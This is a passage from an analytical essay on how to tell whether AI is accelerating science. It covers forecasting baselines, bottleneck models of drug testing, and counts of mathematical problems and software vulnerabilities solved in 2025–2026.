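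Approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010, as the yearly number of approvals began to rise, and Scannell describes a modest recovery since then. *The endless frontier?* (2020), a study of more than 50,000 drug projects from 1990 to 2017, found that in the later years fewer drugs failed at every stage of clinical research and companies gave up on failures sooner. Successful projects increasingly aimed at small groups of patients. The FDA reports that half of the 46 new drugs its drug centre approved in 2025 had a rare-disease designation. Scannell credits modern genetics, which makes it easier to match a drug's mechanism to the patients who will respond. Each new drug now tends to suit fewer people, so doubling the number of approvals would less than double medical progress.

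A forecaster who uses 1950 to 2010 as the baseline would credit AI with a recovery that began well before the forecast period. A baseline from 2010 onwards avoids this mistake but rests on far fewer years.

### A random walk with a slope

Even with a good baseline, a forecaster has to know how far an indicator can stray from it by chance. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for the costs of technologies. They used the natural logarithm of cost, because equal steps on that scale are equal percentage changes, and a step of 0.05 is a change of about 5%. In their model, the logarithm moves each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

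this year's value = last year's value + drift + shock

In a random walk with drift, each year's change is the sum of the drift, which is the underlying rate of progress, and a random shock. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how noisy the series is. Each shock is permanent, unlike the scatter around a straight line. If a shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price.

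To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the average yearly change over the past m years and extends it from the latest value. The variance of the forecast error is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first part of the forecast's error variance comes from the τ future shocks, each of which adds σ². The second comes from estimating the drift as the average of m past changes. That estimate has variance σ²/m, and the same error recurs in each of the τ years, which multiplies the variance by τ². With 20 years of data, the two parts are equal at a horizon of 20 years.

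Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, or forecasting past years using only earlier data. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They estimated drift and noise from five yearly changes at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

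The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks are correlated, so a bad year tends to follow a bad year. A version of the model that included this correlation fitted the errors well. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was also some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast.

This is unusually thorough testing for a forecasting method, but it makes the method look slightly better than it is. The test leaves out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose, and a forecaster choosing technologies in advance can't know which ones will stop improving. The test also covers only costs, so using the formula for scientific indicators assumes that they behave similarly.

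Wright's law, a common alternative, relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. If both methods put an indicator above its baseline, the two results should not count as independent evidence.

### How long a speedup takes to show

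Suppose an indicator of scientific progress has had a drift of 0.05 a year for 20 years, with noise of 0.10. The standard error of a five-year forecast, which is the square root of the variance, is

0.10 × √(5 + 25/20) = 0.25

If AI doubles the drift to 0.10, the indicator gains an extra 0.05 a year and after five years is 0.25 above its baseline, a gap of exactly one standard error. A series with no speedup would end up at least that high about one time in six. The table gives the expected gap in standard errors for three sizes of speedup.

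| Years since the speedup began | Drift doubles | Drift rises fivefold | Drift rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 11.6 |

A tenfold speedup would be clear after one year, but a doubling could go undetected for the whole window. Waiting longer hardly helps detect a doubling, because the uncertainty in projecting the old drift forward grows almost as fast as the gap between that projection and actual progress. With only 20 years of earlier data, the gap would take 80 years to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a departure seriously, and could never exceed 2.24 standard errors.

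A flat reading would count heavily against a tenfold speedup that had already reached the indicator, but it would be only weak evidence against the doubling that the Department of Energy has set as a goal. Even a reading exactly on the doubled path after ten years would favour a doubling over no change by a likelihood ratio of only 2.3. That would raise a forecaster's probability of a doubling from 20% to about 37%.

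These results depend on the assumed noise. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, and their fitted line gives noise of about 0.06 for a drift of 0.05, compared with 0.10 in the example. With noise of 0.06, a doubling would produce a borderline gap of 2.2 standard errors after ten years. Allowing for shocks that come in runs shrinks the ten-year gap. With noise of 0.10 and the correlation that best fitted their data, the gap for a doubling drops from 1.3 standard errors to just under 1. The one-year gap for a tenfold speedup stays at 4.4.

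Faster series tend to be noisier, which also makes a tenfold speedup somewhat less certain to show at once. The same fitted line gives noise of about 0.40 for a drift of 0.50. A series with that drift and noise has roughly a 73% chance of rising more than two standard errors above the old baseline in its first year, and a 92% chance of being that far above it after three years.

Some indicators are much smoother than any of these. If the 2% yearly fall in cancer death rates varied by only half a percentage point, doubling the decline would produce a gap of nearly four standard errors within a year. For such an indicator, the delay in seeing a speedup comes from the time new treatments take to reach patients, which the years in the table don't include.

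### Where the error bars mislead

Many of the most relevant records, such as counts of problems that AI has solved, cover only a few years. If the indicator above had only m = 5 past yearly changes, the forecaster would have to estimate the noise from those same five changes, which would multiply the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 2. The one-year gap for a tenfold speedup would shrink from 4.4 standard errors to 2.9, and the ten-year gap for a doubling would shrink from 1.3 to 0.65. With three past changes, the formula divides by zero and gives no usable standard error.

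Longer records often change in meaning over time. In Farmer and Lafond's data, a television set counts as the same product over decades in which its quality improved dramatically. Scannell makes a similar complaint about drug data, that an FDA approval today is not the same thing as one in the 1960s. Because approvals are counted yearly, the count is itself the pace, and a doubling from about 50 a year to about 100 is much easier to see than a doubled drift. But approvals roughly doubled after 2010, partly because companies turned to rare diseases, and no error formula can detect such a shift. A forecaster can guard against it by also tracking a measure that the shift would not inflate, such as the number of patients eligible for each year's new drugs.

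A one-year jump can also be mistaken for the start of an acceleration. FDA drug approvals rose by almost half, from 37 in 2022 to 55 in 2023, then fell to 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026) describes the 2025 total as in line with recent years. An earlier, longer rise looked like faster science for several years but came from a change in FDA procedure. Bernard Munos, then an adviser to the drug company Eli Lilly, studied approvals from 1950 to 2008 and found a remarkably constant rate except for a 15-year bump. According to the trade magazine PharmExec, the bump peaked at 51 approvals in 1996 because the FDA was clearing a large backlog of applications.

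In the worked example, if the indicator jumps once by 25% and otherwise keeps to its old path, its average growth over five years is about 0.095 a year, nearly double the true drift of 0.05. After those five years, the jump has put the indicator 0.22 above the baseline, and a real doubling of the drift would have put it 0.25 above, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart. By year ten, the jump still accounts for 0.22, while the doubling would have reached 0.50. A forecaster who can't wait that long can leave out the year with the largest change and recalculate the drift. If most of the speedup disappears, it came from one event, and the next step is to find out what happened that year.

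## Why faster discovery may not mean faster results

A good baseline shows when an early indicator, such as the number of new drug candidates, has started to rise. How many of the additional candidates will reach patients, and when, depends on bottlenecks, which are the steps that AI does not speed up and that limit the whole process.

### What limits intelligence

Amodei's essay has its own list of bottlenecks. An air force with plenty of pilots and too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and Amodei argues that a field of research can likewise have more intelligence than it can use. He names five things that can hold it back:

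- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, only slightly further ahead than people can now.
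- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

In biology, he thinks the first three matter most until a drug reaches clinical trials, where human constraints join them.

He still expects roughly tenfold progress, partly because many discoveries could proceed in parallel. He also pictures AI as a "virtual biologist" that would speed up the whole research process, not just data analysis, and he expects the limits to loosen over time. For example, AI might develop a cell test that replaces a slow animal test, or help reform the trial system. He says the key question is how fast the limits will loosen, but he doesn't calculate it.

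### Speeding up one part of a process

A simple formula shows why the speed of the loosening matters so much. Suppose one part of a process takes up a fraction f of the total time, and AI makes that part s times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup, S, when a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster. However large s becomes, S can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f). Computer scientists first used the law for computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents and treats the steps that need human judgment as the part that stays slow.

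Suppose a drug takes 4 years to discover and 9 to test and approve. Discovery is 4/13 of the total, so f is about 0.31. If AI made discovery instant, the total would fall from 13 years to 9, a speedup of only 1.44 times. Much of that gain may already be available. According to Santoro (2026), Insilico Medicine reports going from a biological target to a drug candidate in about 18 months, compared with the usual four to six years. Cutting discovery to 18 months in this example would reduce the total to 10.5 years, a speedup of 1.24 times. Halving the time for testing and approval, with no change to discovery, would help more than instant discovery. It would reduce the total to 8.5 years, a speedup of 1.53 times.

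The formula also helps with interpreting large speedups for single tasks. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed published reports and concluded that the AI of the time could make research about twice as fast. They put the potential of future AI at up to 100 times for mental tasks and 25 times for physical ones. If a project divided its time equally between the two, those figures would make it 40 times faster. But if a tenth of its time went on waiting for cells to grow, and the rest divided equally, the factor would drop to about 8:

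1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.45/100 + 0.45/25) = 8.2

One project in their review, an AI system for engineering proteins, took six months, including shipping delays, to do work that would normally take six to twelve. Its developers thought the system could do the work in one or two weeks if it ran continuously. Hebenstreit and colleagues interviewed eight senior researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments but found large gains plausible in writing and publishing papers.

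### Time per drug and drugs per year

Amdahl's law gives the time one project takes. The acceleration thesis is about how much science achieves per year, which can rise much more than the speed of a single project because many projects can run at once. Gustafson's law, another rule from computing, covers this case. Under it, extra processors can handle more work in the same time, even if no single job finishes much sooner.

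Suppose 10 good candidates, meaning drugs that will eventually win approval, enter testing each year. Testing takes nine years, so 90 of them are in testing at any time. When the clock starts, AI raises the number of good candidates to 100 a year, and testing capacity grows to match. The table shows what an observer would then see.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
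| Good candidates entering testing that year | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Good candidates in testing at the end of the year | 90 | 180 | 540 | 900 | 900 |
| Approvals that year | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Approvals since the clock start, in years' worth at the old rate | – | 1 | 5 | 19 | 39 |
| Speedup factor since the clock start | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

Yearly approvals stay flat for nine years, then rise tenfold. Over the full ten years the speedup factor is 1.9, slightly less than the 2 that would come from meeting the Department of Energy's goal of doubling on the first day. Someone judging the thesis would call it confirmed in year 1 if they counted drugs entering trials, but refuted in year 9 if they counted approvals.

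This pipeline would deliver 50 years' worth of approvals in ten years, the low end of Amodei's prediction, only if testing the new candidates took no more than about 5.9 years. If testing took one year, the pipeline would deliver 99 years' worth. Amodei's prediction for medicine therefore depends heavily on shorter testing, unless discovery speeds up far more than tenfold. With nine years of testing, discovery would have to speed up 41-fold to reach 50 years' worth.

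The example also assumes that testing capacity grows tenfold, since having 900 good candidates in testing instead of 90 takes ten times as many patients, clinics and staff. If capacity stayed fixed, approvals would remain at 10 a year while 90 more good candidates joined the queue annually. Too many candidates can even reduce output. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes this risk in chip design, where AI can propose more variants than engineers and testing tools can check, so the number of accepted changes falls.

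Better selection could relieve part of the shortage. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so companies use much of their testing capacity on drugs that never reach patients. If one in ten succeeds now and AI raised that to two in ten, approvals would double without more drugs entering trials, although the large final trials would need more capacity. However, an observer can't tell in year 1 which candidates are good, and the number entering trials would also rise if AI produced many poor ones, as happened with the huge libraries of molecules in the 1990s.

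### Weak links

Economists generalize the bottleneck argument with the idea of a weak link, a task that people can't make up for a shortage of by doing more of something else. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a set of such tasks, some done by machines and others by people. In his model, the rate of progress depends on the share of tasks AI can perform, how well it performs them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit research as a whole.

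The kind of average used to combine the tasks determines how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and AI makes one of them infinitely productive. An ordinary average would rise without limit, while a harmonic average, which gives more weight to low values, would rise only from 1 to 2. Amdahl's law corresponds to the harmonic average. Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that found bottlenecks of about this strength in the typical field. The study measured how results varied with the people on a team, so the estimate may not apply to machines.

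About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would give a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5. Jones gets 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, because laboratories can also move the money they save to the remaining tasks and do half as much again of each. Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speedup with infinitely productive AI |
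|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold speedup therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human researchers' tasks, however intelligent it is. If AI took over 80% of them, it would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development.

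This narrows the disagreement with Amodei to which tasks people would still do. His virtual biologist would direct experiments as well as plan them, but a person who carries out an experiment on an AI's instructions is still doing a human task in Jones's model. A robot that did the same experiment would remove that weak link. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious for this reason, and argues that human-like robots could speed up real-world experiments at least tenfold. Even then, faster robots would not make a tumour grow sooner. Jones's model also leaves out waiting time. It gives progress per dollar, so a tenfold gain in that figure could still take nine years to reach patients.

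Another economist, Charles Jones, has applied the idea of weak links to the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that making a third of the American economy infinitely productive would raise total output by less than 20%, because the other two-thirds would hold it back. They also simulate two futures in which AI automates both the production of goods and the search for new ideas. If automation continues much as it has since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040.

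In the slower simulation, the first 75 years look the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them. The difference appears only when few weak links remain. If science works similarly, several years of modest gains would provide little evidence about whether a large acceleration will follow.

The simulations are weaker evidence about the pace of science itself. The model assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so science can't be automated first. Jones and Tonetti also asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call heroic. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of their reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon machines will take over the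 last human tasks.

### Slow adoption

Even a finished tool has no effect until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and adopting it. Adoption takes time because individuals must learn the tool and organisations must change their rules and structure around it. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

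In a later guide to their argument, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the two add that AI often speeds up steps that were not the bottleneck. Earlier software had already made those steps efficient, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the bottlenecks slow. In science, they argue, competition can also cancel out the gains. For example, if every laboratory uses AI to write more grant applications, each has to write more to stay as competitive as before.

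Their prediction of slow change does not depend on AI progress slowing down. They write that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's confidence in their view. News of a more capable model therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for a forecaster choosing between their view and Amodei's. However, they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

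The evidence on adoption is mixed. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. Then OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Better product design quickly removed that barrier, but it can't remove the ones created by hospital rules or drug regulation. All eight researchers interviewed by Hebenstreit and colleagues said the scientific community's slow adoption of new tools was a critical bottleneck. Amodei argues that medicine is an unusually good case, because doctors generally use a drug once companies have developed one that works. His argument addresses delays after a drug is approved, but not earlier delays in laboratories and at regulators.

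### How AI could shorten testing

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a very large trial to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if a trial needs 900 patients to detect one drug's benefit, a trial of a drug with three times the benefit needs about 100. More effective drugs would therefore save time and ease the shortage of testing capacity. Amodei thinks a highly effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

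Even a very effective drug has to be tested on many patients to check that it is safe. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients. Some benefits also take years to appear. The COVID vaccine trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease, whereas a drug that prevents Alzheimer's has to be given to healthy people long before most of them would fall ill.

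Researchers can avoid some of that waiting by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that changes early and stands in for the outcome patients care about, as blood pressure can for strokes. Amodei suggests that a reliable marker of ageing may be what lifespan research needs most, because each result could otherwise take decades. But a drug can improve a marker without helping the patient, so researchers first have to show that the marker is reliable by following people until the real outcome appears. That delay comes early in the window, and later drugs that work in a similar way can then be tested with the same marker.

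AI might also predict which drugs will fail. Santoro divides failures into those where the molecule is wrong and those where the biological idea behind it is wrong. He thinks AI has largely solved the first problem, because chemistry has firm rules and plenty of data, but has made little progress on the second. Models can't easily learn the causes of a disease that scientists don't yet understand. Amodei argues that AI would help find those causes by inventing better measuring tools, and would build cell models, animal models or simulations that better predict what happens in people. This is plausible, but researchers would have to check the predictions against human trials before a regulator could rely on them.

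Simpler delays may be easier to remove. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes using AI to search medical records for suitable patients, because recruitment delays many trials. Regulators could also review results as they arrive instead of waiting for a complete application. In the pipeline example, these changes would together need to save a little over three of the nine years to fit 50 years' worth of approvals into the ten-year window.

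### Observations that would separate the two views

Most early news about AI and drugs fits both views, because both expect faster discovery. They differ more on the observations in the table. The dates are rough and assume that the new candidates begin human trials soon after the clock starts.

| Observation | If testing stays slow | If AI shortens testing | Visible from about |
|---|---|---|---|
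| Drugs entering human trials each year | Rises | Rises | Year 1 |
| Share of drugs that pass phase 2 | Little change | Rises | Year 3 |
| Share of drugs that reach phase 3 within four years of their first human trial | Little change | Rises | Year 4 |
| Patients needed in a typical phase 3 trial | Little change | Falls | Year 5 |
| Approvals each year | No change until about year 9 | Rises well before year 9 | Year 5 |

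The third row covers all drugs that entered trials in the same year, whether or not they have finished. An average over finished drugs would mislead, because by year four the only new drugs to have finished are those that took less than four years, so they would look fast even if nothing had changed. If 15% of the drugs that entered trials before the clock start reached phase 3 within four years, compared with 40% of those that entered just after, that would be good evidence of faster testing, provided the later drugs did not fail phase 3 more often because companies had rushed them.

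A forecaster could test the slow-adoption view by checking how soon regulators accept an AI simulation or a new marker in place of an older test. A single approval on such evidence would show little, because regulators already make exceptions for urgent cases. But routine acceptance within three or four years would be hard to reconcile with the view that adoption takes decades.

Breakthroughs in mathematics are weaker evidence about whether faster discovery will bring faster results in medicine, where new treatments have to be tested on patients. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that a computer, by contrast, can check a proof easily.

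## Counts of solved problems in mathematics and computing

Mathematics and computing provide the earliest counts of discoveries because their results are quick to check. By December 2026, researchers and AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems far faster than at any time in the previous three decades. Whether such a count measures scientific progress depends on what it includes and who chose the problems.

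### The public record in August 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked in August 2026 for signs that AI had sped up discovery. Its main conclusions, as reprinted by the website Human Progress, were that discovery of software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) had accelerated sharply, discovery in mathematics had accelerated somewhat, and discovery of optimisations (ways to do the same computation with less time or effort) had not accelerated dramatically.

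METR collected public records of discoveries and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when it thought AI's effects might become visible. It counted all discoveries, whether or not AI had helped. This suits the acceleration thesis, which is about the total pace of science, not AI's share of the credit.

The change in vulnerabilities was easy to see. The last column below shows each partial count for 2026, converted to a yearly rate and divided by the 2025 total.

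| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

METR checked several lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could solve any of them. One was a list of about 100 problems that Ben Green has circulated since 2018. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians solved 13 of them, just under two a year. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, people and AI systems settled two more and half of a third. Even if that half is counted as a full solution, this is weak evidence of a speedup, because at the earlier rate there would be about a one in nine chance of three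 or more solutions in that time.

The list of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős is longer, but its solution dates are unreliable. The website that tracks the problems records when an entry's status changed, which can be decades after someone solved the problem. METR made a rough reconstruction of the dates and found that the pace of solutions increased in 2024, for reasons it could not explain, and again in 2026, when AI systems solved many of the problems.

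The optimisation records covered seven tasks, including training a small language model, compressing text and playing chess. None showed a clear change in the rate of improvement. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and by August its developers had credited a language model with only one small speed improvement. Some of the other records were too sparse to show much. For example, Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems, releases one major version a year, so a speedup that began in January could not yet have appeared in its record. AI companies may also have found faster methods for training their own models and kept them secret.

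### What changed by December

The evidence from mathematics became much stronger within four months. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a fluid's speed can become infinite even when the outside force acting on it is smooth. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before 2026.

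On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes several of the results in computer science. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, slightly beating a standard approximation method is as hard as finding the exact answer. Another shows that random choices give no extra power to computers with very little memory. The release also included new methods for multiplying whole numbers and for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Both methods broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

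On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. He found it with the company's Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The new algorithms are major theoretical results, but they would save almost no computing time. The older methods take about n log n steps for an input of size n, and Aaronson gives the new figure as roughly n (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion numbers, this saves about one step in three trillion, if the methods are otherwise equally efficient. Real programs would not run measurably faster, so these algorithms do not contradict METR's finding about practical optimisations.

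### Two base rates for 100 famous problems

djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a full year was four.

A forecaster can estimate how many to expect from the history of other conjectures. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a study for AI Impacts, took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when people had posed and resolved them. The study used the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes problems that are still open. Suppose 50 conjectures remain open 40 years after someone posed them, and mathematicians settle one that year. The method then lowers the estimated share still open by 1/50. Repeating this for every age gives a curve, and an exponential function with a half-life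 of 117 years fits it closely. An exponential curve means that a problem has the same chance of falling each year, however old it is. This chance is the hazard rate:

ln 2 ÷ 117 = 0.0059, or about 0.6% a year

For 100 problems, this gives about 0.3 expected solutions in six months.

The second estimate uses the history of djbinder's list, which records fewer than 32 solutions in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. That is less than 0.94 a year, or under 0.5 in six months. The two estimates agree well, even though one uses conjectures going back centuries and the other covers only recent decades. The actual count was over 60 times the higher estimate.

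Bergal warns of several biases in the half-life estimate. People may remember an old conjecture more readily if someone solved it, which would make the estimated hazard rate too high. Especially hard problems may also become better known, which would make the estimate too low for conjectures in general. No plausible error of this kind could explain the gap, because the half-life of a famous problem would have to be about 11 months instead of 117 years for the expected number of solutions to be 32.

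### How the list could mislead

Ranking problems by mentions favours those with distinctive names and those in fields that publish many papers. It also favours problems that other results depend on, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which papers often assume is true. This last bias is useful because it gives more weight to problems whose solutions would settle other questions.

Solving a problem can also raise its ranking, because people write about the solution. If a problem had 2,000 mentions before it was solved and gained 50 afterwards, its total would rise by only 2.5%. An increase of that size might bring a few solved problems into the top 100, but it could not account for most of the 32.

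Another ranking suggests that the result does not depend on counting mentions. For *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), ProofAtlas had several language models judge which problem in a pair was more important. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI's October release included proofs for 90 of these 500 problems. At Bergal's hazard rate, about 1.5 of them would be solved in six months. Language models may favour the kinds of problem that similar models can solve, so the two rankings together are better evidence than either alone.

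The 32 solutions may not be 32 separate advances. A proof of a general theorem also settles its special cases, and one new method can solve several related problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that one of his techniques appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Adding lists together can also count the same proof more than once. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, appears on three of the lists that METR checked.

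The table below tests the result with corrections that are probably too harsh. It keeps only 63% of the solutions, the share that were full solutions in the October release according to Leech and colleagues, and counts every two as one advance. It then compares what is left with the best earlier year, as if all four of that year's solutions had come in the same six months.

| Correction, added to those above | Solutions counted | Comparison figure | Ratio |
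|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Count only full solutions | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Treat each pair as one advance | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Compare with the best earlier year | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |

Choosing the six busiest months also exaggerates the change. But the 32 solutions would still average eight a year if spread over the four years from 2023 to 2026, which is twice the previous record for a single year.

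### Failed attempts and minor results

A list of successes is little help in estimating how often AI fails. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 research problems. Its 372 results amount to about 9% of that number. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved only special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted.

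This failure rate matters for judging the model's reliability. It doesn't reduce the number of problems solved, but it raises the cost of each result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about 11 times that, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still far less than a mathematician's salary for a year's work on a problem.

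Errors could shrink the count, though probably not by much. The October release contained 722 manuscripts, nearly two for each problem. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within 24 hours. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 others. About 42% of the results had complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If a tenth of the results without a Lean proof were wrong, the total would fall from 372 to about 350.

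Some apparent discoveries turn out to be old. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed that its GPT-5 model had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that other people had already published. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it doesn't add to the rate of discovery. This error is less likely to affect the 100-problem list, because many experts would know if someone had already solved a famous problem.

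A simple count also gives a minor puzzle the same weight as the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues judge that at least three of the October results are of the highest theoretical interest, comparable to work that wins a Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics. Those three make up 45% of the release's total value if each counts as much as 100 ordinary results, but only 8% if each counts as much as ten. Mathematicians have no agreed way to set these weights.

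A counterexample is a single case that shows a conjecture to be false. A computer can sometimes find one by searching, without producing a theory that helps with other problems. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues also found that they made up about a fifth of the results in the October release. These findings are evidence against the common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples.

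The choice of problems makes progress look broader than it is. Anderson's *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026) describes people picking a listed problem that a respected mathematician has publicised, giving it to a model, and waiting an hour or two. Listed problems therefore attract more attempts than equally important unlisted ones. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (August 2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's problems, an unusual set that may not represent the rest of mathematics.

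A better test uses a list of problems fixed before anyone tries them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems. Mathematicians have rated each problem's importance and estimated how many people have seriously tried it and how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it. Epoch AI expanded the set to 50 problems in July 2026 and removed two, so a forecaster should score the original problems separately.

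Epoch AI has a strict rule for what counts as "solved by AI", and it excluded one solution because its authors could not separate the AI's ideas from their own. This rule is sensible for measuring what AI can do alone, but a forecaster judging whether AI will accelerate science should count that solution, because mathematics gained a result either way.

### Paper counts and shrinking lists

Counts of papers are a poor substitute for counts of solved problems. Combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, had 377 new papers on the preprint site arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July, after averaging 368 a month in 2025. Some of this increase probably reflects new results. But in *Open problems, open mathematics*, the mathematician Auffinger (2026) reports that trainees are rushing out papers because they fear others will quickly carry out ideas they have already shared. He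 also says some colleagues plan to stop posting on arXiv, which would make the count too low.

The number of problems solved per period from a fixed list will eventually fall because the problems run out. If AI solved 32 of 100 problems in six months and the chance of solving each remaining problem stayed the same, the next three half-years would bring about 22, 15 and 10 solutions. The count would fall by about two-thirds even though AI had become no worse at mathematics. It would fall faster if the hardest problems were left until last. A forecaster should therefore track the hazard rate as well as the count, dividing the number solved in each period by the number open at its start.

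The size of the list also limits the speedup it can show. By djbinder's count, more problems were solved in six months than in the previous 34 years, a speedup factor of over 68. But at the old rate of just under one solution a year, all 100 problems would take a little more than a century, so solving them all in ten years would be a speedup factor of only about 11. To measure progress over the full ten years, a forecaster would need to add new problems by a fixed rule.

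Many less famous problems could be added. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 problems, of which 1,939 have formal statements in Lean. It also records failed attempts, which makes success rates easier to estimate. Each year, a forecaster could draw a random sample of 500 problems, check that they are still open, and count how many are solved within 12 months. This would avoid relying on famous problems, which are few and attract more attention, although most of the sampled problems would be less important.

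### Vulnerabilities found and vulnerabilities exploited

Counts of vulnerabilities raise similar questions about importance. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI in the first half of 2026 were rated low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. But the number rated above low severity also rose, from two in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026.

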